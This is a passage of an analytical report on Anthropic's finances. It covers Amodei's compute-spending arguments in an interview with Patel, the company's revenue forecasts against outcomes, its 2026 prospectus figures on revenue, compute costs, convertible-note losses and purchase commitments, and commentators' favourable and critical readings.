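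Amodei also doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more progress than $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave investors very different plans. OpenAI projected an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028, roughly three quarters of its revenue, while Anthropic expected to break even by that year, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic set to become profitable before OpenAI amid AI race* (2025). Smith (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* that OpenAI expected meaningful profits by 2030. OpenAI's plan gives it more compute to meet demand that arrives early, but leaves it with more to pay for than Anthropic if demand is late.

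Patel then asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it was "systematically underinvesting in compute". Amodei said no, and that the forecast was the best the company could give investors when demand is so hard to predict. Patel argued that if more research compute speeds up progress, a company should spend more than half its compute on research and accept having no profit.

Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. Model performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling brings a similar improvement but costs twice as much as the last. In his example, raising research from 50% to 70% of compute multiplies the research budget by only 1.4, about half a doubling. The company might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. On his numbers, moving that $20 billion from serving customers to research would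 cut revenue by $60 billion and turn the $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss.

Diminishing returns alone don't make half the right share, though. At the best split, spending another dollar on research is worth $3, the revenue that dollar would bring in if spent on serving customers. With logarithmic returns and a research budget of $50 billion, this holds when doubling research compute is worth 3 × $50 billion × ln 2, or about $104 billion. If a doubling is worth more, the company should spend more on research. Patel made a similar point when he said that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". Amodei said that 50% wasn't an exact target, and that his argument ruled out only extremes such as 5% or 95%. A company that spent everything on training would have no revenue, and would struggle to raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute.

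Amodei's reply is stronger on timing than on the size of the research budget. A firm that can't predict its revenue within a factor of five has good reason to order less compute than it would like. But as Patel observed, someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars could make the same choice.

Amodei rejected that timeline. He found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, the country of geniuses arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

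Amodei's forecast for the industry's compute fits poorly with that slow case. He guessed that capacity might reach 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and three times as much in 2029. If the industry built at that pace and revenue grew as in the slow case, developers together would face the kind of shortfall that he warned would bankrupt one company.

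### Anthropic's forecasts and what happened

Since early 2025, reporters have published several sets of projections that Anthropic gave to investors. Most come from anonymous sources, and the largest figures are often from optimistic scenarios. *Anthropic Projects Soaring Growth to $34.5 Billion in 2027 Revenue* (Victor and Palazzolo, 2025), in The Information, gave the upper figures for February 2025. *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (Reuters, 2025) added the base case for 2027, which was $12 billion.

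That summer Anthropic raised its most optimistic forecasts by 13% to 28%, according to *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow in 2028* (Muppidi, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* published the yearly figures. In January 2026, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* (Muppidi, 2026) reported a further increase, which Reuters could not immediately verify (Dey, 2026, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* gives the forecast for the second quarter of 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026) gives the latest forecast for 2028.

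| Reported | Projection | Type of forecast | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 and $12 billion in 2027 | Base case | $4.6 billion in 2025; about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
| February 2025 | Revenue of up to $3.7 billion in 2025 and $34.5 billion in 2027 | Optimistic | 2025 revenue about a quarter higher than forecast |
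| November 2025 | Revenue of $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and $70 billion in 2028 | Most optimistic | 2025 slightly below forecast; $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone |
| November 2025 | Break-even by 2028 | Not stated | Operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, loss in the third |
| January 2026 | Revenue of up to $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027 | Upper figure for 2026; not stated for 2027 | About $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
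| January 2026 | Positive cash flow from 2028, a year later than planned | Not stated | Positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 |
| May 2026 | Second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and operating profit of $559 million | Estimate during the quarter | $11.6 billion and $974 million |
| August 2026 | Revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028 | Not stated | Not yet known |

Anthropic's revenue forecasts were mostly too low. In nine months of 2026, it earned nearly as much as it had projected for all of 2027 in its optimistic forecast from February 2025. It also underestimated its costs. Deep News reported that the company cut its estimate of its 2025 gross margin from 50% to 40% because running its models for paying customers cost 23% more than planned.

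The January 2026 revision fits Amodei's account of profit well. Anthropic raised its revenue forecast but postponed its target for positive cash flow, because it expected the costs of training and running models to grow even faster. Revenue then far exceeded the new forecast, and the company made an operating profit within months. In May it expected compute to take 56 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue, according to Quartz (2026), but the actual figure was 48 cents. Amodei had told Patel in February that a profit in 2026 was possible if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic also warned investors that the profit might not last through the year, as PYMNTS reported, and it made a loss in the next quarter.

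A run of low forecasts during a boom doesn't mean that the next ones will be low too. The forecast for 2028 almost tripled in a year, from $70 billion to as much as $200 billion, which leaves much less room for revenue to exceed it. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects about $685 billion in 2030, nearly 150 times the 2025 figure. Goldman is helping to sell the shares, and a company that ordered compute based on its forecast would be making the bet that Amodei told Patel he wouldn't make.

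## What Anthropic's accounts show about paying for its own growth

Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra, citing the amended prospectus, reports revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion. The operating loss includes the costs of running the business, such as research, but excludes interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. In 2025, the company lost about $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, excluding a $34 billion accounting charge that Dina reported.

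The first version of the prospectus covered results through the end of June. Anthropic added the third quarter on November 2 in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited.

| | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.55 billion | $4.38 billion | – | – | $0.58 |
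| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.96 billion | – | – | $0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $3.01 billion | –$1.67 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $5.03 billion | $0.97 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.66 billion | –$0.57 billion | $1.72 |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | $18.81 billion | $15.69 billion | –$1.26 billion | $1.77 |

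Some of the quarterly compute figures are calculated from Anthropic's totals and ratios, so they are approximate.

The second-quarter profit was Anthropic's first, and the company made a loss in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Compute costs grew 78%. In the amendment, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

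Short-term compute made up half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic said it costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, but didn't give the difference. The difference needn't have been large to cause the loss, since the company would have broken even if the short-term compute had been 11% cheaper. Without the donation charge, it would have made $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's cash flow looks better than its profit. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year and about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Part of the gap comes from non-cash costs, such as shares for employees and the donation charge. Anthropic leaves both out of its adjusted operating income, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. Shares given to employees are still a cost, because they reduce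 the other owners' stakes in the company.

### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of that loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not to the costs of developing or selling AI.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, with the right to exchange the loan for 1% of the shares. If the company's value rises to $250 billion, that 1% is worth $2.5 billion. The company then records a $1.5 billion loss, even though it pays out no cash, because what it owes the investor is now worth $1.5 billion more.

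Anthropic's valuation rose by about the same factor in early 2026, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found another $8.8 billion of first-half losses that also came from revaluing agreements with note buyers. The two items total $103 billion.

The charges matter to shareholders because the note holders obtained a claim on shares at far below their later price. But the charges grow when investors become more optimistic about Anthropic, so the net loss can increase even as the business gets stronger. The operating result and cash flow are much better measures of whether customers are paying for the company's compute.

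### What moved compute efficiency

The table's last column shows what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all compute and infrastructure expense, including compute for research. A ratio above 1 means that sales of current models cover the compute used both to serve customers and to develop future models.

The ratio of revenue to compute expense was only 0.4 in the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, by Parekh's figures. It passed 1 early in 2026. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, the ratio tripled because revenue grew 13-fold while compute expense grew 4.3-fold.

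Revenue per dollar of compute then fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Revenue had risen by about $3.15 for each additional dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, but rose by only $1.25 between the second and third. This change is large, though comparing single quarters can be misleading because research compute may bring in revenue much later.

The price of short-term compute could explain the entire fall in the ratio. If that compute cost about one and a half times as much as long-term capacity, buying all compute at the long-term price would have kept the ratio at 2.08. Anthropic's price cuts for customers explain a little of the fall. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, and adding that money back would raise the third-quarter ratio to only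 1.78.

A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee a profit, because Anthropic also pays salaries, cloud providers' commissions and other costs. In the third quarter these costs equaled 45% of revenue, so the company needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even. Without the donation charge, a ratio of 1.50 would have been enough.

### Serving costs and profit by model

Compute efficiency includes the cost of research, which gross margin leaves out. The 85% gross margin for the first half of 2026 depends on Kahn's cost figures of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research. Together, these costs exceed the total compute bill.

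The figures are consistent if the $9.7 billion is Anthropic's entire research and development budget, including salaries. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion imply total operating costs of $16.98 billion. Serving, research, and the $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships add up to $15.27 billion, which leaves a plausible $1.7 billion for administration. In that case, research used at most $6.5 billion of compute, and at least $3.2 billion of the research budget went to staff, data and other things.

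The 85% margin warrants some caution because it is more than double the 40% Anthropic had expected for 2025. It would be too high if Anthropic recorded some serving costs elsewhere, for instance by treating free use of Claude as marketing. A rough lower limit is 45%, which is what the margin would have been if all compute spending had gone to serving customers rather than to research.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of whether its models are profitable together, but not individually, because they don't give revenue, serving costs or training costs for each model. In 2025 its total operating costs, including research, salaries and serving customers, were about $12.6 billion, the sum of its revenue and its loss before the accounting charge. At an 85% margin, its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, more than all its operating costs in 2025. At a 45% margin, it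 would have been $7.3 billion, or 58% of those costs, with the second half of the year still to come.

This supports Amodei's claim for Anthropic's models as a group, although some of the models it sold in early 2026 also benefited from research that year. It doesn't show that each model paid for itself, because one successful model could have covered the cost of several failures. The $13.9 billion also covered the $9.7 billion of research in the same six months, which meets the harder condition for scaling to pay for itself (k at least as large as g). Amodei's own examples do not meet that condition.

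### Paying for the compute on order

The next round of compute is much larger. By November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

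Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is under agreements that Anthropic can end or whose starting conditions it has yet to meet. The remainder, about three quarters of the total, is firm. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity. It also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion, not included in the total, under agreements that don't fix a dollar amount.

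Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute and infrastructure in the twelve months to September 2026. Its commitments due over the next twelve months total $69.8 billion, which is more than three times as much and slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If revenue stopped growing, these commitments would exceed it, leaving nothing for salaries.

If other costs stay at 33% of revenue, their level in the third quarter without the donation charge, Anthropic would need about $105 billion in revenue over the twelve months to cover both those costs and the commitments. Revenue would have to grow by 18% a quarter to reach that total. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, but by only 23% over the latest three months, based on Sacra's run-rate figures of $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. The first year of payments therefore looks affordable from revenue,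 though without much room for growth to slow further. At 10% a quarter, Anthropic would fall about $12 billion short.

Anthropic has plenty of cash to cover a gap of that size. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing. This was more than was reported on the first day of trading, because the underwriters had used their option to buy extra shares. It sold another $26.0 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Together, its September holdings and the share sales come to about $250 billion before fees.

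Nearly all of this money came from investors. Operations had produced $6.6 billion in nine months, while the November share sales raised $117.6 billion, about 18 times as much. Some of the investors who bought shares also sell Anthropic chips and computing, so part of what they invested will return to them as payment.

Anthropic might survive its longer commitments without being able to pay for them from sales alone. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have about $192 billion from customers, after other costs, to put toward the $447.5 billion due by then. Adding the $250 billion in cash would bring it within $6 billion of the full amount, but investors would then have paid more than half the bill. To pay it all from sales, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $158 billion a year, more than twice the third-quarter rate. It would need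 even more to buy any compute beyond what it has already ordered.

Customers have promised very little of that revenue. At the end of September, contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future sales, up from $10.8 billion in June but only a fifth of its commitments for the next year. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and large buyers can switch models or cut their spending. So far, they have mostly stayed and spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the same customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier.

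### Favorable and cautious readings

Most commentators accept these figures but disagree about whether the first half of 2026 is a good guide to later years. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow in the first half. He points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had built its business with only about $10 billion of investors' cash. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, so "profitable" fits its cash flow and its second quarter but not its operating result for the half-year.

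The technology blogger Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, had doubted any claim of profit. In September, before the prospectus was public, he complained that Anthropic was giving the press stories of profitability based on accounting methods it wouldn't define. The prospectus largely resolves this complaint for the second quarter, because the $974 million profit is an ordinary operating profit, calculated after deducting the cost of employees' shares.

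In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) praises the results but concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending on compute. Tully, who is more cautious, similarly finds that the business is performing very well but that its costs, unlike its sales, are locked in.

The harshest critic, Ed Zitron (2026), who writes a technology industry newsletter, accuses Anthropic in *Exit Liquidity* of "intentionally misleading investors at a scale unseen in the history of IPOs." He argues that its obligations have made it a completely different company from the one that reported the second-quarter profit. He quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky, who expects the business to become much more capital-intensive.

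The prospectus disclosed the commitments Zitron objects to, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of deceit. Some critics also suspected Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October filing. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full results to the standard of a prospectus, and predicted that the next amendment would include them. That amendment came five days after he wrote and included the results.

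Zitron and Kedrosky have a stronger case on capital spending. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, because it rented most of its computing. It now plans to buy some chips itself, and Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost. A company that buys $5 billion of chips and spreads the expense over five years pays the cash at the start but reports a cost of only $1 billion a year. Anthropic's operating profit and compute efficiency could therefore look healthy while it spent far more cash than it earned.

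Anthropic says long-term capacity will replace the expensive short-term compute that caused the third-quarter loss. It is therefore relying on the same commitments that worry critics to fix that loss. These commitments lower the price of compute, but Anthropic may have to pay for them for years, whereas it could drop the short-term compute fairly quickly.

Whether they pay off depends on demand, which Zitron also doubts. He cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who finds no financial payoff from AI at companies outside the technology sector and says they are starting to treat it as a cost to control. The ninefold rise in spending by existing customers is strong evidence that customers had not broadly cut back by September, but it covers a whole year and could hide a recent slowdown.

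Williams considers the slower growth in the third quarter the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Mowshowitz attributes it mainly to competition, because OpenAI's models had improved and users disliked several of Anthropic's. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The October run-rate did not yet show this, but the shares still opened 34% above the offer price when trading began on November 19, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).
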